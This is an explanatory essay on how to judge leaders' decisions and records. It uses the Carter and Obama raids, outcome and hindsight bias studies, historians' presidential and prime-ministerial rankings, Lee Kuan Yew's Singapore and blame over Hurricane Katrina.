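Suppose one ruler makes the right choice 60% of the time and another decides by tossing a coin. The first would be valuable to have in charge. Over 20 important decisions, the first will get 12 right on average, but the second will get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time. Requiring 15 right choices would exclude the second ruler 98% of the time, but it would also exclude the first seven times out of eight.

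A standard calculation shows how long the list has to be. The observer wants at most a 5% chance of mistaking a coin for a good ruler, and an 80% chance of recognising a good ruler. The number of decisions needed depends on how good the ruler is:

| Share of decisions the ruler gets right | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 40 |

A superforecaster can answer 150 questions in little more than a year. A head of government who made ten major decisions a year would need 15 years to make that many, and the decisions would also have to be independent of each other. The decision to invade a country and the choice of a general to lead the invasion, for example, are not independent.

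Choosing the most successful ruler from a large group makes the problem worse, as it does in forecasting tournaments. If 200 rulers each made 20 decisions by tossing a coin, about four would get at least 15 right, and historians could easily find reasons for their success.

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which decisions were right, and a decision's outcome is an unreliable guide to that.

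## Two military raids judged by their results

Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama each sent helicopters by night into a foreign country without its permission. In April 1980 Carter tried to rescue the Americans whom Iranian militants were holding hostage in Tehran. The mission ended at a refuelling site in the desert, where a collision killed eight servicemen. In May 2011 Obama sent a team that killed Osama bin Laden at a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without losing any of its members.

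Carter came to believe that the failed rescue did much to lose him the November 1980 election, although all 52 remaining hostages came home alive the following January. Obama's vice-president, Joe Biden, told voters in 2012 that bin Laden was dead and General Motors was alive. The results made Carter look hapless and Obama look bold, but whether each chose well depends on the odds of success when he ordered the raid.

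### Carter's eight helicopters

Carter's planners did not know where in the embassy compound the hostages were. According to *Desert One* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they had to prepare to search up to six buildings, which meant more soldiers and therefore more helicopters. Eight helicopters would fly nearly 600 nautical miles from an aircraft carrier to the refuelling site, and the planners had decided in advance that the mission needed six working when they arrived.

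Only five helicopters were fit to go on. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning about a rotor blade, another turned back in a dust cloud when its instruments failed, and a third helicopter arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. The commanders recommended giving up, and Carter agreed. The fatal collision happened as the force prepared to leave.

Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway investigated for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). They called the mission high-risk but said it had "a good chance of success", which could mean 40% or 80%. The first stage can at least be calculated. If each helicopter works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

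*chance of at least six working out of eight = 28p⁶(1 − p)² + 8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸*

The three terms are the chances that exactly six, seven and eight helicopters work. 28 is the number of pairs that could fail.

| Chance that each helicopter works | At least six of eight | At least six of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 68% | 92% |

If each helicopter was 90% reliable, the plan would still leave fewer than six about one time in 26, so failure alone does not show that the plan was bad. It is some evidence that the helicopters were less than 90% reliable. Suppose an observer saw a 90% chance that the helicopters were 90% reliable and a 10% chance that they were 75% reliable. After learning only that fewer than six were left, the observer should be about 52% sure of the 90% figure.

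Before the raid, Carter's planners studied eighteen months of reliability records for that type of helicopter, which seemed to support sending eight. Holloway's group would have preferred at least ten, but accepted that more helicopters would have made discovery more likely. It also warned that an investigation after a failure will almost certainly find data showing that eight was too few.

The formula is too optimistic if one cause, such as a dust cloud, can disable several helicopters at once. Suppose each helicopter is 95% reliable on four nights out of five and 70% reliable on the fifth, when there is dust. Average reliability is still 90%, but the chance of having at least six helicopters falls from 96% to 91%. In the actual raid, dust contributed to only one of the three losses. Because of strict radio silence, nobody told that pilot that the weather ahead was clear. He said he would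 probably have continued if he had known, and with his helicopter the mission could have gone on.

Six helicopters would not have guaranteed a rescue, since the soldiers still had to reach Tehran unseen and storm the embassy. If those later stages had a 60% chance of success, the whole mission would have had only a 58% chance, even with a 96% chance of getting past the desert. Holloway's group nevertheless agreed unanimously that the decision to go ahead "was justified". But it examined military questions, not the negotiations with Iran, so its conclusion does not settle whether Carter should have kept negotiating.

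The public version of the report appeared about ten weeks before the election. The Christian Science Monitor stressed that the mission had too few helicopters and did too little to check the weather. A New Zealand newspaper covered the same report under the headline *‘Bad luck’ foiled rescue attempt*.

### Obama's conflicting probabilities

Obama's advisers gave him different estimates of the chance that bin Laden lived in the compound. The evidence was circumstantial, and some of it would also have fitted a drug dealer or another rich recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, drew on journalists' accounts of a meeting in March 2011. The CIA officer leading the hunt put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most of those present were near 80%, but some said 40% or even 30%.

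Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser report that he settled on about 50%, and WUSF (2014) replayed a television interview in which he called it "a 55-45 situation". The economist Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, doubts that Obama meant to give odds and thinks he was saying he had to decide without knowing.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single figure. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who can't tell the urns apart and draws from one of them has a 60% chance of getting a red marble. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the chance were 60%. The five figures from the March meeting average 61%, and counting each adviser separately would probably give a higher average, because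 most advisers were near 80%.

The gap between 50% and 61% may not have mattered much. Assume the raid would succeed if bin Laden was there and fail if he wasn't. At 50%, Obama should have ordered it if success would do more good than failure would do harm. At 61%, he should have ordered it even if success would do only about two-thirds as much good as failure would do harm. A president who thought the good and the harm were about equal would have had a reason to go ahead at 61% but no clear reason either way at 50%.

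Friedman and Zeckhauser think advisers should also say how much new information might change their estimate. If another month of watching the house could change a 60% estimate that bin Laden is there to 20% or 95%, there is a strong case for waiting, unless he might leave in the meantime. Waiting gains little if nothing is likely to change the estimate.

If there was a 60% chance that bin Laden was in the compound, the same order based on the same evidence would have sent American troops to the wrong house 40% of the time. Commentators would then have compared Obama with Carter. Even in the successful raid, one helicopter crash-landed in the compound, and some of the team had to leave on a reserve aircraft.

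The result also made the most confident adviser look best. A forecast of 95% earns a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 40% earns 0.36, but a single event is weak evidence of which adviser forecasts better. Presidents also face particularly hard decisions. In an interview that Wei quotes in *Real life probability quiz*, Obama said that other people settle the questions anyone is certain about, so even a president who chooses well should expect a fair number of failures.

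### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result rather than by what could be known when it was made. To test for it, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students the odds and asked them to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

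Two of the later experiments come closer to the problem of choosing a ruler. In one, Baron and Hershey asked people to predict a doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Good results raised the predictions by about 3.4 points, although participants were told that the doctor had not performed the operation and knew no more than they did.

In the other study, 111 students imagined a partner choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. Some students read that the partner tried the mystery deck, then switched to the half-red deck, and won both times. Of these, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. When the partner made the same choices and lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing partner had chosen better, because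 drawing a black card from the mystery deck was a reason to switch. The winning partner had switched after drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Only 44 people said results should not count, and they showed the bias too. Most of the others thought results should count, so they were applying a principle they accepted. Most of Baron and Hershey's students had rejected that principle when asked.

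Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more foreseeable than it was. It distorts a judge's estimate of the odds, whereas outcome bias can appear even when the judge knows the odds. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reported the classic experiments. Students in Israel read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who learned that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won. That group put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who had heard no result.

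In all 24 such comparisons, hearing that something had happened raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the result, the average rise was still 9.2 points.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, also lists two later failures, from 2024 and 2025. The evidence for outcome bias in the heart example is stronger than that for hindsight bias in Fischhoff's task.

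### When results are fair evidence

In both kinds of experiment, the person judging knows as much as the person who decided, which is rarely true of citizens. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the person who decided knew, especially if that person has a reason to hide it.

Suppose a citizen believes that half of all presidents plan raids carefully and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half plan carelessly and succeed 40% of the time. The citizen hears only that a raid has failed. Careful presidents fail 20% of the time and careless ones 60%, so the chance that this president was careful drops from 50% to 25%. After a success it would rise to 67%. Neither change reflects bias. But if the citizen then reads the plans and sees that the raid had an 80% chance of success, the failure should no longer count against the president.

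By this reasoning, Americans who knew almost nothing about the rescue attempt in April 1980 could fairly think somewhat less of Carter. Once Holloway's group published its findings, people should have given less weight to the failure itself and more to the details of the planning. How much less depends on whether they trusted six officers to judge an operation by their own armed forces.

Results can also teach people about the world, as a card from the mystery deck does. The 1980 raid gave later planners a reason to send more spare helicopters, even if the original planners could not have known they needed them. Hindsight bias and learning can occur together. In a 2023 study, which *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to repeat, people who misremembered their old estimates also made better new ones. It is still a mistake to blame people for not knowing something that was only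 learned after they made their decision.

### Judging the process

One can judge how the president decided on a raid, rather than how it turned out, by using records made at the time. Good records would show which options the president considered, what chance of success the advisers gave each one, who objected and why, and what would make the force turn back. Carter's planners did well on the last point. The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* confirms that they had set the minimum of six helicopters beforehand. They kept to it under great pressure.

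In other respects their process was poor. The whole force never rehearsed the final plan together, and the pilots did not know about the dust, although the weather specialists did. As far as Holloway's group could discover, nobody had issued a complete written plan, and the Joint Chiefs relied on spoken briefings. Secrecy was the reason for many of these choices, and it also left later judges with fewer documents.

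A leader who expects people to read the records can stage a good decision-making process. In July 1965 Lyndon Johnson held meetings about whether to send many more troops to Vietnam, and the diplomat George Ball argued against it. The political scientist Larry Berman later argued that the debate was largely for show. Four days before the first meeting, the deputy defence secretary had sent a cable saying that Johnson already intended to approve the troops. Without the cable, the minutes would look like evidence that Johnson had an open mind.

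A sincere and careful process can also fail. In November 1970 American troops raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam after weeks of rehearsal. They carried out the plan well and lost nobody, but the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners months earlier.

People who judge a decision process usually know the outcome, and Fischhoff's students could not ignore it when he asked them to. An inquiry into a routine decision could give its reviewers the documents and withhold the result, but this is impossible for a famous raid because the reviewers already know how it turned out.

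Governments also hold inquiries much more often after failures than after successes. Holloway's group examined 23 issues in the Iranian mission, some of which had no effect on the outcome. A panel that studied the Abbottabad raid as closely would have had to explain a crashed helicopter and probability estimates that confused the president.

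## Historians' rankings and the meaning of good government

Holloway's group examined one decision by one president, but historians have been rating whole presidencies since 1948. They should be better placed than anyone else to judge a ruler's track record, because they often have access to papers that voters never saw and write long after the quarrels of the time have ended. They also agree with one another about many presidents. But their ratings depend partly on what they think a president should do, and people disagree about that.

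### How the surveys work

The historian Arthur Schlesinger ran the first survey, which *Life* magazine published. He asked 55 historians to rate each president as great, near great, average, below average or a failure. Rottinghaus and Vaughn (2017) write in *Presidential Greatness and Political Science* that Abraham Lincoln was the only president all 55 called great. Schlesinger repeated the survey with 75 historians in 1962, and his son did so in 1996 with 32 people, two of them politicians.

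Later organisers replaced the five classes with numbers. C-SPAN, a broadcaster that covers American politics, has run four surveys since 2000. For its *Total Scores/Overall Rankings* (2021), 142 historians and other observers marked each president from 1 to 10 on ten qualities, such as crisis leadership, moral authority and relations with Congress. C-SPAN turns the average mark for each quality into a score out of 100 and adds up the ten scores, for a maximum of 1,000.

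The Presidential Greatness Project, which mainly surveys political scientists, uses a single score for overall greatness, from 0 (failure) to 100 (great). *Who experts consider to be the greatest president is changing*, by the project's organisers, Rottinghaus and Vaughn (2024), reports 154 usable responses to their latest survey, but the University of Houston counts 191. The larger number is more plausible because WHYY's *In historians’ Presidents Day survey* reports that 170 respondents named Donald Trump as a polarizing president.

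Since 2004, the University of Leeds has surveyed academics about British prime ministers. The Conversation reports that 93 academics took part in 2021 and rated each prime minister since 1945 from 0 (highly unsuccessful) to 10 (highly successful).

The Presidential Greatness Project does not define greatness, and C-SPAN does not define its ten qualities. One respondent may take "economic management" to mean fast growth, and another low debt.

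### What stays the same and what moves

The top and bottom of the American list hardly change. In all four C-SPAN surveys, Lincoln, George Washington, Franklin Roosevelt and Theodore Roosevelt took the first four places, and Franklin Pierce, Andrew Johnson and James Buchanan took the last three. The same top four and Thomas Jefferson are the top five in Siena College Research Institute's *American Presidents* (2022), as they have been in Siena's polls for 40 years. The psychologist Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, combined the major surveys into one measure and found a reliability of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

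That figure measures only how much historians agree, and they may agree partly because they read the same books and one another's work. They can also change their minds together. In 1948 they ranked Andrew Johnson, who opposed civil rights for freed slaves after the Civil War, 19th out of 29 presidents, but by 1996 they ranked him 37th out of 39.

Two other presidents moved a long way in the Presidential Greatness Project between 2015 and 2024. Rottinghaus and Vaughn report that Ulysses S. Grant rose from 26th to 17th and Andrew Jackson fell from 9th to 21st. The University of Houston puts Grant 28th in 2015, which is probably right, because the 2024 article also gives Barack Obama's 2015 rank as 16th, while the organisers' 2017 paper had him 18th. Rottinghaus and Vaughn say that such changes mostly come from shifts in scholars' values rather than new discoveries. The University of Houston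 attributes Jackson's fall largely to his record on Native Americans. Historians have always known that he signed the 1830 law that drove whole nations off their land.

In C-SPAN's category rankings, Grant rose from 18th to 6th for pursuing equal justice between 2000 and 2021, perhaps because historians now give him more credit for sending troops against the Ku Klux Klan. But he rose in the other nine categories too, including from 37th to 28th in economic management and from 33rd to 18th in international relations. New biographies may explain some of this, but it also looks like a halo effect, in which a better opinion of a person raises their scores in every category. Simonton doubts that a halo effect explains the agreement between surveys, because in one large survey the ratings for character and integrity did not closely follow the others. C-SPAN's respondents can also tell some qualities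 apart, since they ranked Bill Clinton 5th for economic management and 38th for moral authority. Still, Grant's rise in all ten categories is hard to explain without some halo effect.

British politicians' reputations change in the same way. The Political Quarterly's *The Good, the Not so Good, and Liz Truss* describes two surveys in which members of parliament rated prime ministers from 0 to 10. Margaret Thatcher, Clement Attlee, Tony Blair and Winston Churchill took the top four places in both 2013 and 2023. Gordon Brown rose from last of 12 to ninth of 16. Even if the four newer prime ministers added in 2023 all ranked below him, he must also have overtaken at least three of his predecessors. Some of his rise may be due to different MPs answering, but his record as prime minister did not change between the surveys, because he left office in 2010.

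### Two panels and Joe Biden

The 2024 Presidential Greatness survey put Joe Biden 14th and Trump last of 45. In December 2025 PragerU, a conservative media organisation, published a ranking that put Biden last of 42. According to The Washington Times (2025), PragerU invited 535 scholars, commentators and politicians, and 155 replied. It left out Trump, who was still in office, and two presidents who had served too briefly.

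| President | Presidential Greatness Project, 2024 | PragerU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 1 | 2 |
| Washington | 3 | 1 |
| Jefferson | 5 | 5 |
| Eisenhower | 8 | 6 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 2 | 20 |
| Obama | 7 | 38 |
| Lyndon Johnson | 9 | 35 |
| Biden | 14 | 42 |
| Reagan | 16 | 3 |
| Coolidge | 34 | 4 |

The panels nearly agree about Washington, Lincoln and Jefferson. They disagree most about presidents who expanded the federal government or tried to shrink it, and Americans still argue about how large it should be.

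PragerU's *Presidential Rankings Survey* says that most earlier rankings came from "a narrow, left-leaning perspective". The respondents do lean left. Rottinghaus and Vaughn report that 54% of respondents to the first Presidential Greatness survey were Democrats and 17% were Republicans. In the 2021 Leeds survey, 60% of the academics who named a party would have voted Labour and 13% Conservative. But party loyalty can't explain everything, since the Leeds academics ranked Thatcher, a Conservative, second, and Republican respondents to the 2024 American survey also placed Trump in their bottom five. PragerU's panel, which included Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is no more neutral.

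When a panel is divided, its average may be an opinion that almost nobody holds. In a 2005 survey for the *Wall Street Journal*, Democratic-leaning scholars ranked George W. Bush the sixth-worst president and Republican-leaning scholars ranked him the sixth-best, so he came out as average. The public is just as split over Trump. *Americans rank best recent presidents* (Mesa, 2026) reports a November poll in which people ranked the four presidents since 2001. In that poll, 28% ranked Trump first and 52% ranked him last. His average rank works out to 2.85, or roughly third, but only 9% ranked him third.

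In Britain, raters' views on Europe sometimes matter as much as their party. The Leeds academics gave Boris Johnson 3.5 out of 10 on average, but the minority who wanted to stay out of the European Union gave him 6.2, which would have put him among the top five prime ministers since the war. Among the Conservative MPs who answered in 2023, those who had supported leaving rated Edward Heath 2.6 points lower than those who had supported remaining. Both groups knew that Heath had taken Britain into the European Community, but they disagreed about whether that was an achievement.

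### What predicts a high rank

Simonton can predict historians' ratings quite accurately without looking at most of what a president did. His equation uses six facts:

- how many years the president served;
- how many of those were years of war;
- whether somebody assassinated the president;
- whether the president was already a war hero;
- whether the administration had a major scandal, which lowers the rating;
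- the president's "intellectual brilliance".

Together the six facts account for 82% of the variation in ratings. To measure brilliance, Simonton's team took descriptions of presidents from reference works, removed all identifying details, and had independent raters tick adjectives such as "curious", "inventive" and "wise". Jefferson scored highest and Warren Harding lowest. The descriptions still reflect their writers' opinions, though, and a writer who admires Jefferson's presidency is more likely to call him wise. The other five facts alone account for 77% of the variation.

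Some of these facts have nothing to do with governing well. Being shot is not evidence that a president governed well, and war heroes usually fought their battles before becoming president. Other facts are ambiguous. Presidents who serve longer may rank higher because voters re-elect good ones, or because eight years give them more time for memorable acts than four. The same question applies to the British surveys. The eight prime ministers whom MPs rated highest in 2023 had served for almost eight years on average, and the bottom eight for less than two and a half.

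Prime ministers also start in different circumstances. The Leeds academics gave an average of 5.25 to those who first took office by winning an election, and 4.37 to those who took over from a colleague in mid-term. Seldon (2024), in *The Impossible Office?*, points out that Blair began with a huge majority, a united party and a strong economy, while John Major inherited a divided party that had been in power for 11 years. A fair comparison would be between Major and a prime minister who started in a similar position.

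The oddest case is William Henry Harrison, who died after a month as president. In the 2024 survey, 92 respondents named him as especially hard to assess, yet the panel gave him 26 out of 100. Under shrinkage, a president with almost no record would get a mark close to the average. The scholars seem to have treated his lack of achievements as evidence of poor ability.

Henderson and Gochenour think that historians reward American deaths in war, something worse than long service. Their paper *War and Presidential Greatness* (2012) ranked 40 presidents by the share of the American population that died fighting on the president's side, and compared that ranking with C-SPAN's 2009 scores. After allowing for years in office, brilliance, war heroism, assassination and economic growth, they found that each step up the ranking of deaths went with about 10 extra points out of 1,000. The difference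 between the top of the ranking and the 22 presidents with no war deaths comes to about 175 points, which in that survey separated 5th place from 20th.

They worry that presidents who want to be remembered will notice. Theodore Roosevelt complained after leaving office that nobody would know Lincoln's name if he had lived in peacetime. Martin Van Buren avoided a war on the border with Canada in the 1830s and gets little credit for it. Nobody can count how many people would have died in a war that never happened.

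The statistical evidence is weaker than the argument. Henderson and Gochenour counted Revolutionary War deaths for Washington, though that war ended years before he became president, but did not count Second World War deaths for Dwight Eisenhower. The blog post *Henderson and Gochenour on Presidential Greatness* (2012) removed Washington's war deaths and gave Buchanan, whom historians blame for failing to prevent the Civil War, the same number as Lincoln. With these changes, the link between deaths and greatness disappeared. Removing Washington's war deaths is reasonable, but the change to Buchanan is more doubtful because it assigns deaths to a president on the grounds that historians think badly of him. The post makes both changes at once, so it does not show how much the result depends on Washington alone.

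The working paper's data also contain mistakes. They list William McKinley as not assassinated, although he was assassinated in 1901, and they give Richard Nixon 1.69 years in office instead of about five and a half. With only 40 presidents, a few wrong entries can affect the results.

Another objection is that a great crisis may cause both the deaths and the reputation. Historians may admire Lincoln for saving the Union and ending slavery, which he could not have done without a terrible war. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Path to Greatness?* summarises a similar argument by the political scientist David Gray Adler. Seven of the dozen presidents whom historians often call great or near great held office in wartime, but four of those seven did not owe their standing to their conduct as commander in chief. Lyndon Johnson is the clearest example, since C-SPAN's respondents put him 11th overall but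 39th in international relations, probably because of Vietnam.

Reilly and Geloso later repeated the test with more historical data and more control variables. They found that historians tended to favor presidents who oversaw intense wars in surveys conducted since 2000, but that the effect was weaker in surveys from the middle and late twentieth century. This supports Henderson and Gochenour's finding for recent surveys but weakens their warning as it applies to earlier presidents, because a president in 1960 had less to gain from historians by fighting. The difference between the surveys is also more evidence that historians' standards change.

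### Changing the weights

People who agreed on all the facts about every president could still rank the presidents differently. PragerU told its respondents to consider faithfulness to the Constitution, prosperity, foreign policy and the difficulty of the times, and let them decide how much each should count. A scholar quoted in The New Republic's *The 10 Best—and 10 Worst—Presidents in American History* praises presidents who used the federal government to solve large problems and improve millions of lives. Henderson and Gochenour mention two economists, Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway, who instead gave presidents credit for cutting federal spending as a share of the economy. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal counts in his favour by the scholar's test and against him by the economists'.

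C-SPAN gives its ten qualities equal weight, which is itself a choice. Persuasion, vision, administrative skill and relations with Congress all concern a president's ability to get things done, so this ability accounts for 40% of the total, while equal justice accounts for 10%. The 2021 scores of Ronald Reagan and Lyndon Johnson show how much the weighting can matter.

| Quality | Reagan | Johnson |
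|---|---|---|
| Public persuasion | 89.1 | 64.1 |
| Crisis leadership | 69.0 | 57.5 |
| Economic management | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Moral authority | 65.4 | 54.8 |
| International relations | 73.8 | 39.7 |
| Administrative skills | 52.1 | 68.9 |
| Relations with Congress | 68.4 | 80.7 |
| Vision and agenda | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Equal justice for all | 46.0 | 86.2 |
| Performance in context of the times | 73.0 | 65.0 |
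| **Total, equal weights** | **681** | **654** |
| **Total, equal justice counted twice** | **727** | **740** |

Reagan is ahead on seven qualities and wins by 28 points when all ten count equally. Johnson, who signed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, leads by 40 points on equal justice. He would win overall if equal justice counted more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the other qualities, or 16% of the total instead of 10%. Leaving out international relations would also put Johnson ahead, by 614 to 608. A historian can tell a citizen what Johnson did about voting rights and in Vietnam, but knowing more history does not give the historian a better claim to decide how much each should count.

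Some comparisons survive any change of weights. Lincoln scored higher than Theodore Roosevelt on all ten qualities, so Lincoln's total will be higher however anyone weights them. The general rule follows from the way the total works:

*total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 10 × score 10)*

A ruler who scores at least as well as another on every criterion, and better on at least one, ranks higher under any set of positive weights. But if the other ruler is ahead on even one criterion, someone who cares enough about that criterion will prefer the other ruler.

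Few pairs of rulers meet this condition, but some rankings are much harder to reverse by changing the weights than others. Washington beat Lincoln on international relations and on relations with Congress, so Lincoln's first place depends on the weights. However, relations with Congress alone would have to count more than 11 times as much as any other quality before Washington overtook him. Most people would reject such weights, but many would accept the ones that put Johnson above Reagan.

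The rule also assumes that people accept the scores and the list of criteria. C-SPAN's survey has no category for civil liberties, and Lincoln let the army imprison civilians without trial during the Civil War. If the survey added that category, another president might score higher than Lincoln on it.

Seldon thinks ranked lists of prime ministers are nearly meaningless because there are no agreed criteria for success. He sorts them into six groups instead and refuses to rank them within a group. This avoids implying that the 11th was clearly better than the 12th, but he still has to decide who belongs in the top group. His main test is whether a prime minister changed the course of the country. A voter who liked the course the country was already on might prefer someone from a lower group.

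### Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and people who agree on most of the facts about his rule still disagree about whether it was good government.

Lee's defenders begin with the conditions he inherited. Singapore had little land, no oil and high unemployment. Race riots killed more than 30 people in 1964, and Malaysia expelled the city from its federation the next year. By the time Lee stepped down, income per person had risen from about 430 dollars in 1960 to about 12,000, before adjusting for inflation. Infant deaths had fallen from about 35 per thousand births to fewer than 7, and most families owned a flat that the state had built. Lee's government investigated its own ministers for bribery, and Singapore regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in Transparency International's index. In their study of growth, Easterly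 and Pennings also count him among the few leaders whose effect can be distinguished from random variation.

On this view, almost everyone in Singapore gained from Lee's rule, while the restrictions on politics directly affected far fewer people. A new state with racial tension and an active communist movement could not safely allow the kind of opposition that a settled democracy can. Lee also held regular elections with a secret ballot, and his party won them all.

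His critics reply that the elections were not a fair test. In February 1963, seven months before a general election, a security council of Singaporean, British and Malayan representatives ordered the arrest of more than 100 people, including leaders of the main opposition party. Lee's government held Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition legislator, for more than 22 years without trial. Lee sued political opponents for defamation, and a 1974 law increased his government's power over newspapers. His party won every seat in the four general elections from 1968 to 1980.

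Singapore became rich and clean under Lee. The best argument against him is that people are entitled to a say in how they are governed, even when the government is competent, and that a ruler who locks up rivals wrongs the citizens who might have voted for them. Critics also doubt that prosperity required the arrests. Botswana under Seretse Khama grew very fast with opposition parties in parliament, and Hong Kong became rich with a much freer press. Neither comparison is close, since Botswana had diamonds and Hong Kong was a British colony without an elected government.

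Better evidence about how the economy would have done without the restrictions could narrow the disagreement over whether they helped it. But suppose a perfect study showed that they had added a percentage point a year to growth. A defender could then say that the growth justified the restrictions, while a critic could answer that no rate of growth justifies holding Chia for 22 years without trial. This critic treats respect for basic liberties as a condition that a ruler must meet before prosperity counts at all. A weighted total can't capture that view, because however much weight it gives liberty, enough prosperity can make up for its absence.

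The restrictions also left Singaporeans with weaker evidence for judging Lee. They read about his record in newspapers that needed his government's permission to print, and the rivals he imprisoned could not build records of their own.

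## Credit, blame and control of the statistics

Lee's government could limit what newspapers printed about his record. Politicians who face a free press have less control over their coverage, but they still claim credit for good results and blame other people for bad ones. Some also pressure the officials who produce the statistics.

### Who was to blame for Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina hit Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, most of the city flooded, and more than 1,300 people died across the region.

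Three levels of government shared responsibility for protecting New Orleans residents from Hurricane Katrina. Mayor Ray Nagin ran the city's police and its evacuation. Governor Kathleen Blanco commanded the Louisiana National Guard and had to ask the federal government for help. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was supposed to send supplies and coordinate the federal response. Army engineers had built most of the levees, but local boards maintained them.

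A select committee of the House of Representatives found failures at every level of government in its February 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, *A Failure of Initiative*. It concluded that Governor Blanco and Mayor Nagin had adequate warning 56 hours before the storm arrived but ordered everyone to leave New Orleans only 19 hours before. It also found that Homeland Security carried out parts of the national response plan late or not at all, and that President George W. Bush might have improved the response by getting involved sooner.

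By then the officials had spent months blaming one another. Days after the storm, a senior Bush official told the *Washington Post* that Blanco had still not declared a state of emergency. She had declared one eight days earlier, according to the fact-checking website Snopes, and the newspaper had to print a correction. The Washington Times (2005) reports that Blanco refused to let the federal government take over the evacuation. Blanco was angry about the buses that federal officials had promised. Nearly 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car, and *Breakdowns Marked Path From Hurricane to Anarchy* (Lipton, Drew and colleagues, 2005) reports that only a fraction of the 500 promised buses had come three nights into the flood. Nagin complained in the Los Angeles Times' *New Orleans Mayor Backs Off Criticism* that nobody at the state or federal level had set clear lines of command.

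FEMA's director, Michael Brown, resigned two weeks after Hurricane Katrina. The Los Angeles Times' *Brown Tries to Deflect Blame* reports that he then told the House committee that Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, and New Orleans's mayor, Ray Nagin, had ordered the evacuation too late and that Homeland Security had cut his agency's budget. Brown defended his competence by citing his track record, which included more than 150 disasters. But the committee found that the usual system, in which states and cities ask for what they need, works for most disasters and broke down in this one. Brown's experience of ordinary disasters was therefore weak evidence that he could manage a catastrophe.

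Democratic leaders refused to appoint members to the committee because Republicans would control it. Republican control makes the committee's criticism of Bush's administration more credible, since Republicans had no partisan reason to invent it, but its criticism of Blanco and Nagin, both Democrats, needs more checking. Blanco said that the evacuation began on the Saturday, two days before the storm, and that more than 90% of the region's people got out. The committee agreed that most people had left safely, but its complaint was about those who stayed.

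Even a neutral inquiry could not have divided the deaths neatly among the officials. Suppose 100 people without cars would have survived only if they had received both an early order to leave and a bus. The mayor can truthfully say that an earlier order alone would have saved nobody, and the official in charge of the buses can say the same about the buses. Now suppose either one would have been enough. Each official could then have saved all 100 people, so adding up the deaths each could have prevented gives 200, although only 100 people died. When failures combine like this, there may be no correct way to give each official a percentage of the blame.

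### Party labels and job titles

In May 2006, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo surveyed 397 American adults to test how citizens divide blame among several officials (START, *Assigning Blame*, 2006). Participants ranked seven officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both.

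Party labels made people blame officials of the opposite party more, while job titles made people's judgements follow the officials' duties more closely. Each group had few participants, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, found that job titles moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. The titles could have made partisan disagreement worse, because the two groups disagree about how much the federal government should do. Citizens seem able to use information about responsibility when somebody gives it to them.

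A track record helps less when officials share a responsibility. *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?* uses four surveys to show that voters tend to blame a state's economic problems on whichever of the governor and the president belongs to the other party. This bias can persist even when voters agree about the problem. In the first weeks of COVID, Democrats and Republicans changed their views of the danger in similar ways, but Democrats increasingly blamed President Trump and Republicans did not.

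### Claiming credit and avoiding blame

The political scientist David Mayhew explained in 1974 why members of Congress work so hard to claim credit. According to *Credit Claiming and Accountability (2025)*, he argued that voters who believe a member "can make pleasing things happen" will want to keep that member in office. But few voters can trace a new bridge to one legislator among hundreds, so the legislator has to tell them.

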